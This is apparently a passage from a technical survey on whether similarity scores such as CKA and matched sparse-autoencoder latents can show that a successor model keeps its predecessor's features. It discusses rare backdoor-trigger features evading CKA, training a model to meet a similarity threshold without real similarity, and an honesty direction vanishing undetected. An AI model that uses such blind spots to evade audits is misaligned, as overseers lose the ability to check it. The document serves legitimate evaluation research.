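A variance as small as 0.1 can belong to a strong feature that is rarely active. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, at ten times the standard deviation of the other directions, has a variance of about 0.001 × 10² = 0.1. A feature that detects a backdoor's trigger could easily be this rare.

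The other scores don't do much better. CCA is exactly 1, because each of the predecessor's 100 directions still has a perfect match. SVCCA discards the new direction before comparing the layers. Procrustes distance, which ranges from 0 to 2, is 0.0099 when the new direction has a variance of 1 and 0.0010 when it has a variance of 0.1. The tokens that activate the feature may get entirely new neighbors, but they are too few to change the average neighbor overlap much. Researchers can look at the overlap for each input before averaging, which might show where the change is.

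CKA's weighting explains its result. If $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the variances and directions of $X$'s principal components (its uncorrelated directions in order of variance), expressed as patterns over the inputs, and $\mu_j$ and $t_j$ are the same for $Y$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot t_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

Each match between components counts in proportion to the product of their variances, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance in both models gets a hundredth of the weight.

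Ding and colleagues showed that this matters in a real language model, BERT. They deleted principal components from its last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained probes on what was left to tell positive from negative film reviews. A score counted as detecting the deletion once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between two BERTs trained with different seeds. CKA detected it only after 97% of the components were gone, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%.

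Because PWCCA is so sensitive, it gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two BERTs trained from different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. A change of seed therefore looked larger than a large change in depth. Procrustes distance was a compromise that could distinguish layers at least four or five layers apart.

### Outliers, shifted points and small samples

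Large but irrelevant changes can also move CKA a great deal. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the activations all move the same distance $c$ in one direction while a set $S$ stays put. If $S$ is a share $\rho$ of the inputs, no more than half, then as $c$ grows linear CKA between the original and the shifted copy approaches

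$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of } S\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D},$$

where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. The same limit holds if only one input moves, with that input as $S$. With 10,000 inputs, a $D$ of 100 and an outlier that began at a typical length, the limit is about 0.001, although 9,999 of the activations are identical.

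Such a shift may not affect the next layer at all, since that layer's weights can be at right angles to the direction of movement. Davari and colleagues moved a group of an image classifier's activations in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and the shifted activations quickly fell to 0, yet the same linear classifier still sorted both with over 90% accuracy.

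Outliers can raise the score too, if both models have them. This is a concern for language models, whose first-token activations are unusually long. Suppose each passage has 100 tokens, the first token's activation always has length 10 and points the same way, and the other activations have a typical length of 1 and spread evenly over 100 directions. Two models that agreed on nothing except the first token would still have a CKA of about 0.97. Researchers should drop such tokens, or at least report the score with and without them.

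Too few inputs also inflate CKA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random tables. When both have $p$ columns and $n$ rows, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+n+1}.$$

For layers of 4,096 numbers, pure noise would score 0.89 with 500 inputs, 0.29 with 10,000 and 0.04 with 100,000. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions than random numbers, so their scores are usually inflated less.

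The inflation comes from the diagonal of each matrix of dot products, where every input is compared with itself. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this. It ranges from −1 to 1 and stays near 0 for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues also recommend recomputing the score after shuffling the rows of one table, so that matching rows no longer come from the same input. When they compared image networks with brain scans, shuffling reduced debiased CKA to zero but hardly changed ordinary CKA, so most of the apparent similarity in the ordinary score had nothing to do with the images.

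A score also needs enough inputs to be stable. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a small $\sigma$ still varied slightly more even with 30,000. Comparing models of different width and depth requires a further correction, which the next section explains.

### Scores and what the networks do

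*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares 24 similarity scores on six tests. Two tests check whether a score tracks differences in models' accuracy or predictions. Three check whether it can separate groups of models trained in different ways, such as on true or random labels. The last checks whether layers score as less similar the further apart they are. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for models that process graphs. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related score.

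CKA ranked first but did not do well on every test. One test groups models by how much they rely on a planted shortcut, a clue in the training text that gives away the answer. These models differ in which features they use, which is close to what a developer wants to know about a successor. On BERT models trained to judge film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and neighbor overlap scored 0.64, where 1 means the measure separates the groups perfectly. When the groups differed instead in how many training labels were random, CKA scored 0.59 and neighbor overlap scored 0.35. The benchmark compared models only at their final hidden layer, so the rankings may not hold for the middle layers that most comparisons use.

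Joining two networks tests more directly whether their layers are interchangeable. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues took the activations at one layer of an image classifier, passed them through a learned linear map with a constant offset, and fed the result into the later layers of a second classifier. If the joined network classifies images accurately, the second network can use what the first one represents. Networks that differed only in their starting weights could usually be joined with little loss of accuracy.

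CKA was a poor guide to how well the joined network worked. As the researchers trained the connecting map, the joined network improved, but the CKA between the mapped activations and the second network's own activations fell. They also joined a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA without losing accuracy. Accuracy barely changed even though CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for two separately trained networks of a similar type after joining.

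A high CKA also doesn't guarantee that one layer can replace another. CKA ignores rotations, but the rest of a trained network doesn't, so a rotated copy of a layer can have a CKA of 1 with the original and still be useless to the layers above it until someone rotates it back. Csiszárik and colleagues found that when they limited the connecting map to a few directions, the directions with the most variance were not the best ones to keep, which is further evidence that variance is an unreliable measure of importance.

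Davari and colleagues trained a classifier with 85.9% accuracy to keep its outputs while making the CKA between its layers match a target they had chosen in advance. They could make all the layers look alike, or make a chart of the scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy staying above 85%. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a developer who required a high CKA for release, and then trained the successor to meet it, could get a high score without the similarity that CKA is supposed to measure.

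### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Similarity scores can still be informative when the models share an origin and the difference is large. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a new task to Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small assistant model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. The tasks were solving mathematics problems, answering science questions and using software tools.

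One study trained successors of a model on new tasks, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. It compared each successor with the original using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbors in both models. The inputs were random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new tasks. Among successors with similar accuracy on the new task, the similarity score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Results on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same after reinforcement learning but fell after supervised fine-tuning.

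This agrees with the earlier function-calling experiments, in which a small amount of reinforcement learning changed a model no more than a new seed did. But in a toy version of the experiment with a small image network, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the change in the network's output probabilities on the new task predicted forgetting better than the change in its activations. The output change explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the size of the activation change explained 52 to 55%. In the language models, the output change explained 71%.

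A score of 0.94 on general text such as Wikipedia also gives little information about the successor's values. The text may not activate features related to values, and even if it does, a change in those features could be too small to affect the score. Reinforcement learning can be unsafe even though it leaves most representations alone. For example, the changes behind GPT-4o's sycophancy included a new reward signal.

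### What a score can certify

A high CKA score shows that two layers arrange the main variation in the tested inputs in nearly the same way, provided there are enough inputs, the score is debiased and outliers have been checked for. A score clearly below the range for reruns of the same training means that something substantial has changed. Comparing the scores of different layers can then show where to look more closely.

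A high score can't rule out important new features in the successor, however strict the threshold. In the example with 100 directions, the successor could add about 200 new uncorrelated directions of variance 0.1 each and still have a CKA of 0.99 with the predecessor.

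## Whether independently trained networks represent things alike

The features of a successor trained from scratch can have counterparts in its predecessor only if separate training runs lead to similar representations.

Older evidence surveyed in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that independently trained networks represent things at least partly alike. In 2015 Li and colleagues found that separately trained image networks develop groups of neurons with overlapping functions. In 2021 Roeder and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two models that make identical predictions have representations that differ only by a linear map. But a successor is supposed to make different predictions from its predecessor, so the proof doesn't settle whether their representations are alike.

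### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photos and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a model trained on enough of either would come to represent that world. The researchers expect larger and more general models to be more alike, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and because large networks are better at finding the best ones and tend toward simple solutions.

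They prove a version of this for an idealized world made of separate events. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, its representation $f$ satisfies

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c ,$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together and $c$ is a constant. Suppose dogs and leashes each appear 10% of the time, and together 4% of the time. Chance alone would bring them together 1% of the time, so the logarithm is log 4, or 1.39. If every event has exactly one photo and exactly one sentence, the photos occur together exactly as often as the sentences do, and an image model and a text model will learn the same dot products up to a constant.

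Real photos and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of believing in freedom of speech, which a sentence can easily express but is hard to show in a photo. Honesty and harmlessness are abstract in the same way. This mismatch is less of a problem when both models learn from text, as a language model and its successor do.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. They then ran language models on 1,024 Wikipedia captions and vision models on the matching images, and found that better language models were more similar to the vision models. They measured this similarity by neighbor overlap, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbors that two models have in common. The score never rose above 0.16, so on average at most about 1.6 of the ten captions nearest to a given caption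 matched the ten images nearest to its image. Unrelated models would average about 0.1 matches out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. They chose this score partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

### Width, depth and the score expected by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more similar for reasons unrelated to what they represent.

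One reason is width, which inflates CKA when there are too few inputs. In this experiment the ratio of coordinates to inputs ran from 0.19 to 8, so by the approximation in the previous section, random activations would score about 0.16 at the smallest width and 0.89 at the largest. Neighbor overlap hardly has this problem. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's $k$ neighbors in one model has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being a neighbor in the other, whatever the width. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs, that chance is about 0.01.

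Depth can inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, as Huh and colleagues did. Deeper models have more layer pairs, and the highest chance score tends to rise with the number of pairs, just as the highest of ten dice rolls averages 5.8 while a single roll averages 3.5.

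Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the whole procedure would report if the models were unrelated:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the second model's inputs so that the pairs no longer match, using the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 200.
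5. Sort the 200 shuffled results together with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and take the value 95% of the way up, the 191st of 201, as the threshold $c$.
6. Report the calibrated score

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right).$$

A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. Suppose a wide pair of models has a raw CKA of 0.90 and a threshold of 0.88, while a narrow pair has a raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.02/0.12 = 0.17 and 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, so the narrow pair is further above chance despite its much lower raw score. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work, because the maximum still grows with depth.

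The method assumes that under the null hypothesis any input could be swapped with any other. Tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so a token-by-token comparison of language models would have to restrict the shuffles to account for that similarity. The threshold also only tests whether two models have anything in common at all. A developer who wants to know whether a successor changed unusually much still needs reruns of the same training for comparison.

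### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image and caption experiment with all 204 pairings of 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each score, they measured the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, as a similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
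| Neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A correlation measures how steadily a score rises, not how steeply, so 0.86 is compatible with the weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw in CKA. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the convergence of global geometry largely disappears, although 0.45 is still a trend, if a weaker one. Inputs increasingly have the same neighbors across models, but the distances between neighbors still differ, since a version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no similarity after calibration.

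Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis. Two models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighborhoods, but models can share neighborhoods and still differ in overall geometry.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, objects that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations instead of a shared reality. This is a problem for the Platonic claim, but it matters less for comparing a model with its successor, because two models can have matching features even if both misrepresent the world in the same way.

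### Relationships without distances

Neighbor overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two differences, using the same 204 pairs and the same calibration.

You and colleagues needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree. This tree can be built by linking the two closest inputs, then repeatedly adding the shortest link that joins two unconnected groups, until all the inputs are connected. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance, and the score generally rose with model size. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods.

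However, the tree is less global than this suggests, because it always contains the link between each input and its nearest neighbor, and those links make up at least half of the tree. This may largely explain why tree overlap and neighbor overlap ranked the 204 pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

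Their result on distances is clearer. They kept the shared links but gave each one a weight,

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ demands closer agreement. The table gives the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other, and how much of the calibrated score remained on average.

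| $\tau$ | Weight at a 10% mismatch | Neighbor overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores necessarily fell as the criterion tightened, since the weights shrink by construction, but both scores also rose less steeply with model size. Larger models group inputs more similarly, but this trend is much weaker for exact distances. Local and global agreement diverged only under very strict criteria. At $\tau$ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs were still significant for neighbor overlap, compared with 40.2% for tree overlap.

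### A rotation between models

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how models' internal states affect their output. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues had introduced that July. The Jacobian $J_\ell$ is a table of how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in layer $\ell$ changes slightly, averaged over many texts. Each word $t$ also has an output vector $u_t$, which the model multiplies with its final state to score that word. Combining them gives

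$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t ,$$

the direction in layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, there or later in the text. If $v_t$ is (1, 2), adding 0.1 to the second coordinate raises the word's score by about 0.2. Murphy and Brostow call the geometry of all these vectors the model's J-space.

One study compared how 23 language models from five families arrange 1,456 English words. Similarity between models of different families, measured by debiased CKA, rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. The output vectors alone scored 0.64, so much of the similarity exists before the intermediate layers contribute anything. Similarity grew with model size up to about a billion parameters and then leveled off, so there is little reason to expect successors to keep getting easier to match as they grow.

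Murphy and Brostow then tested whether a rotation could translate between models. They fitted it on 6,000 words and used it to translate the vectors of 300 other words into a model from another family. Adding a translated vector at mid-depth made the intended word the top prediction 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own vector. They also compared how the translated and native vectors affected other words, since adding the vector for "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". These side effects had a rank correlation of 0.78, which is 92% of the 0.85 reached by the best unrestricted linear map.

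The same method worked across media, with less success the further apart the models were:

- In Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, vectors carried from language models changed the object it reported in 87% of tests. Its own vectors did so in 99%.
- In SDXL, an image generator, carried vectors changed the object it drew in 55% of images, compared with 89% for its own.
- In image classifiers trained without any text, carried vectors raised the score of the intended category in all 437 pairings, but only by 23% as much as the classifier's own vectors. Related categories shared about two-thirds of the increase.

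It failed for some image models that learn without category labels, such as DINOv2. Even with an added classifier, their J-spaces resembled those of language models less than a control with random layers did.

Normalization may be part of the explanation. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a fixed length before each layer. A network could compensate for a rotation of its stream, but not for stretching some directions more than others, because the rescaling would distort the result. Normalization thus fixes the angles within each model, but it can't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic hypothesis explains the similarity, but they leave the question open.

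### Whether the results conflict

Independently trained networks seem to differ by more than a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance, so two models that differed only by a rotation would have exactly the same global geometry, but Gröger and colleagues found little convergence in global geometry.

But the rotation is approximate. On a scale where 1 is an exact rotation, language models scored 0.77 in late layers, compared with 0.40 for shuffled words. The studies also compare different things. Gröger et al. and You et al. used activations for captions and images to test whether language and vision models become more similar as they become more capable. Murphy and Brostow's strongest results are about how similar language models are to each other, based on vectors for single words. When they compared language models with text-free image classifiers, debiased CKA in J-space was only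 0.34.

The choice of inputs matters too, because a representation depends on the data as well as the model, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. The closest evidence for a language model and its successor is the comparison between language models, where ordinary activations for the same words also had a debiased CKA of 0.76. That is encouraging for matching features, at least for common words.

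### Shared neighbors and a direction for honesty

None of this guarantees that a direction for honesty in the predecessor has a counterpart in the successor. Suppose the predecessor places four answers at 0, 1, 3 and 7 along one direction, according to their topic. The first and third answers are honest, and the other two are deceptive. It also places the honest answers at +0.1 and the deceptive ones at −0.1 along a second direction. The successor places the answers at the same positions along the first direction but has no second direction.

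Every answer has the same neighbors in both models, in the same order. The spanning trees are identical, no distance between answers differs by more than 2%, and CKA is above 0.999. Yet a probe can perfectly separate honest from deceptive answers in the predecessor, while no linear probe can in the successor, because the successor's representations lie along a single line on which honest and deceptive answers alternate. Distances depend mostly on topic, so comparing neighbors doesn't detect this loss.

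A low score is just as inconclusive. The text-free classifiers and the language models shared only about a quarter of their nearest neighbors in J-space, yet steering transferred in every pairing.

The J-space results are also limited because the vector for the word "honest" makes a model more likely to write "honest", which is different from making it tell the truth. In a small test on character traits, Murphy and Brostow used a rotation fitted on words to carry persona vectors between four assistant models. The carried vectors pushed behavior in the right direction, with an average of 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. Some trait directions therefore have at least partial counterparts in separately trained models, but a developer has to establish this for each trait by finding the direction in both models and testing it.

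## Matching features found separately in each model

The most direct way to check whether a predecessor's feature has a counterpart in the successor is to train an SAE on each model and pair the latents. Pairing neurons would understate what the models have in common, because of superposition. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show that if a neuron in one network represents a single feature, and its best match in the other mixes $n$ independent features equally, including that one, their correlation is only $1/\sqrt{n}$. For three features that is 0.58, although both networks represent the feature. In an experiment with 64 artificial features, small networks with different seeds combined the same features differently in their neurons. With 16 or 32 neurons per network, pairing SAE latents gave a much better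 match than pairing neurons.

### From correlations to pairs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on one layer of each model, and run both models on the same text.
2. Measure how similar each latent in one SAE is to each latent in the other, usually by the correlation between their strengths across tokens. If the models share coordinates, as a model and its fine-tuned version roughly do, the cosine between decoder vectors is an alternative that needs no text.
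3. Assign each latent a partner.
4. Discard weak pairs. For cosines, a common threshold is 0.7.
5. Count the latents left without a partner, or test whether the matched latents are arranged alike in the two models.

The third step is less simple than it looks. Suppose each SAE has three latents, with these correlations:

| | Successor 1 | Successor 2 | Successor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
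| Predecessor 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Predecessor 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A greedy method takes the highest correlation first. It pairs predecessor 1 with successor 1 (0.9), then predecessor 3 with successor 3 (0.6), which leaves predecessor 2 with successor 2 (0.3), for a total of 1.8. The best assignment instead pairs predecessor 1 with successor 2 and predecessor 2 with successor 1, at 0.8 each, and keeps the third pair, which raises the total to 2.2. With a threshold of 0.7, predecessor 2 would wrongly appear to have no counterpart under the greedy method.

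The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one assignment without checking every possibility. Researchers can also drop the one-to-one rule and match each predecessor latent to the most similar successor latent. Predecessor latents 1 and 2 would then both match successor latent 1, and successor latent 2 would be unmatched.

The choice of matching rule seems to matter little with real SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that the sets of latents matched by the Hungarian algorithm and by the many-to-one rule overlapped by 98%.

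The measure of similarity matters more. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that decoder vectors and activations can disagree completely. Two latents can add the same direction without ever being active on the same token, or always be active together and add unrelated directions. For two SAEs at the same point in one model, and as long as the later layers respond roughly linearly, the similarity of two latents' effects on the output is

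$$\rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is a form of correlation between their activations and $J$ is the Jacobian from that layer to the output. If $\rho_{jk}$ is 0.9 and the cosine is 0.5, the effects have a similarity of only 0.45. A high activation correlation alone therefore doesn't show that two latents do the same thing.

### Feature spaces across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) produced an early result for separate language models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used models with the same tokenizer and paired latents by activation correlation on at most 30,000 tokens. They then removed pairs whose strongest tokens were punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Usually 10 to 30% of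 pairs remained.

Next they put the decoder vectors of the surviving pairs into two tables, one per model, with matched features in the same row, and compared the tables with SVCCA and RSA. The rows are features instead of inputs, so the scores measure whether features relate to one another similarly in both models. Between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA, which depends on distances between features, was only 0.195, though this was also far above chance. Early and late layers matched less well than middle ones.

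Lan and colleagues also scored groups of latents, each of which responded to words for one kind of concept. The table gives SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each pair of models, with the average for shuffled pairings in brackets.

| Concept group | Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
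| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotions matched well in both the Pythia and Gemma models. Countries came second in Pythia, but their score in Gemma did not differ significantly from that of shuffled pairings, so the ranking may not carry over to other models. Most groups had only 21 to 51 latents, and no group covers honesty or refusal. The scores describe only latents that had already passed tests for agreement, so they are evidence that the models share some features but not that they share most.

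In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and found a similar peak, an SVCCA of 0.73 in the middle layers. They also merged pairs of concept groups. Nature and people together scored 0.63, but countries and people together scored 0.03, below the average for shuffled pairings. They suggest that models don't group countries with people, but the two scores come from different pairs of layers, which could also explain the difference.

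Matching no longer requires the models to share a tokenizer. Ognev and colleagues matched separately trained SAEs across four models from different families, after aligning the text. For each matched pair of latents, they counted how many of the 50 positions where one was most active were also among the top 50 for the other. The median was 15, compared with a chance level of zero, but a dictionary trained jointly on all four models reached 37.

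### Two SAEs of one model disagree

These comparisons change both the model and the SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the SAE. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order but different seeds. They then matched latents between the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the encoder vectors $w_i$ and once using the decoder vectors $d_i$. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

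Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Llama is also a larger model, which could explain part of the difference, but the overlap fell within Pythia too as the SAEs grew. Longer training increased the overlap. Even so, when Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

The overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents for each activation and set the rest to zero. Standard ReLU SAEs gave more overlap. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, 81% of latents in a ReLU SAE reappeared in nearly every rerun, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with about as many active latents. However, the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for the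 TopK SAE).

Unmatched latents can look meaningful. One in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it responded to fragments of longer words, often in other languages. An auditor who found the citation latent only in the successor might conclude that the successor had learned something new about law. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still got high-scoring automatic explanations, although few of them reappeared across seeds.

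Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs to find out what the unstable latents are. About 10% of latents reappeared in at most one rerun in twenty, and longer training lowered this share only to about 8%. Together, however, these latents occupied much the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs seem to divide the same region of activation space differently. For example, if one SAE has three latents at right angles and another has a latent midway between all three, the midway latent has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of them and counts as unmatched.

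Most unstable latents seem to matter little. Removing them hurt reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. But they were active less than half as often as stable latents, and a rare but important feature may barely affect averages like these.

### Agreement on a partner is not a close match

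Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder matchings to agree and the cosines to be high. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues showed that these two conditions can give very different results. They trained SAEs on small amounts of data and matched each to a same-model reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of activations instead of to each one.

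| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

An assignment only identifies the best available partner, which can still be a poor match. In one moderately aligned pair that both matchings chose, the latent from the small SAE responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

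Some of the agreement may come from the SAEs having started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. The experiment varied the amount of data, so its percentages don't measure variation between seeds. They do show that a developer shouldn't report agreement between matchings as the share of features that two models have in common. A developer can't rely on good reconstruction instead, since the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference.

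### One feature, several latents

Feature splitting causes false mismatches between SAEs that capture the same information. One may have a single latent for a concept while the other has several narrower ones. Ognev and colleagues, for example, found two latents for the word "United" in one dictionary.

Suvorikova and colleagues calculate the effect for an ideal case in which exactly one of the narrower latents is active whenever the broad latent would be. If a narrow latent accounts for a share $s$ of the broad latent's total squared activation, its correlation with the broad latent is $\sqrt{s}$. This correlation is 0.71 for each latent when the broad latent splits into two equal parts, and 0.5 when it splits into four. With a threshold of 0.7, the four-way split leaves all five latents unmatched, and it would look as if one model had lost a feature and the other had gained four.

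In a related problem called absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit it because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because another latent represents that word.

Optimal transport can handle both cases better than one-to-one matching. It gives each latent a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation, then divides that weight among partners in the other SAE so that the weighted average dissimilarity between partners is as low as possible. In a small model trained on children's stories, the method assigned 99% of the weight of a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad" to one latent in another SAE. This made up only 55% of the second latent's weight, so the two overlap but aren't equivalent. The shares depend on the text and on a smoothing setting, and Suvorikova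 and colleagues caution that they don't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the output.

### How much mismatch to expect

Unmatched latents are evidence of a difference between models only if they make up a larger share than they would between two SAEs of the same model. Suppose 58% of latents have no match between two SAEs of the predecessor, and 60% have no match between an SAE of the predecessor and an SAE of the successor. Only the two-point difference could reflect a change in the model, and it may be within the variation from one pair of SAEs to the next.

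The baseline has to use the same text, similarity measure and filters as the comparison between models. Its SAEs also need to start from different random seeds, because SAEs that share a seed could look more reproducible than they are. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed.

In the GPT-2 experiment, about 8,550 of the 16,384 latents reappeared in at least 95% of reruns. If a successor had exactly the same features and its SAEs recovered them just as reliably, one SAE of the successor could still miss up to 5% of these latents, producing as many as 430 false differences. Three SAEs with independent seeds would all miss a given latent with a probability of at most 0.05³, which reduces the expected number of false differences to about one. This works only for stable latents, because one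 that reappears half the time would be missing from all three SAEs in one case out of eight.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six statistics from a single SAE can predict which latents are stable, with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how close a latent's decoder vector is to its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE. Crowded latents reappeared more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70m worked almost as well on larger Pythia models and somewhat less well on GPT-2. An auditor could use such a predictor to decide which unmatched latents to examine more closely, but not to show that the successor lacks them.

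### Universal SAEs

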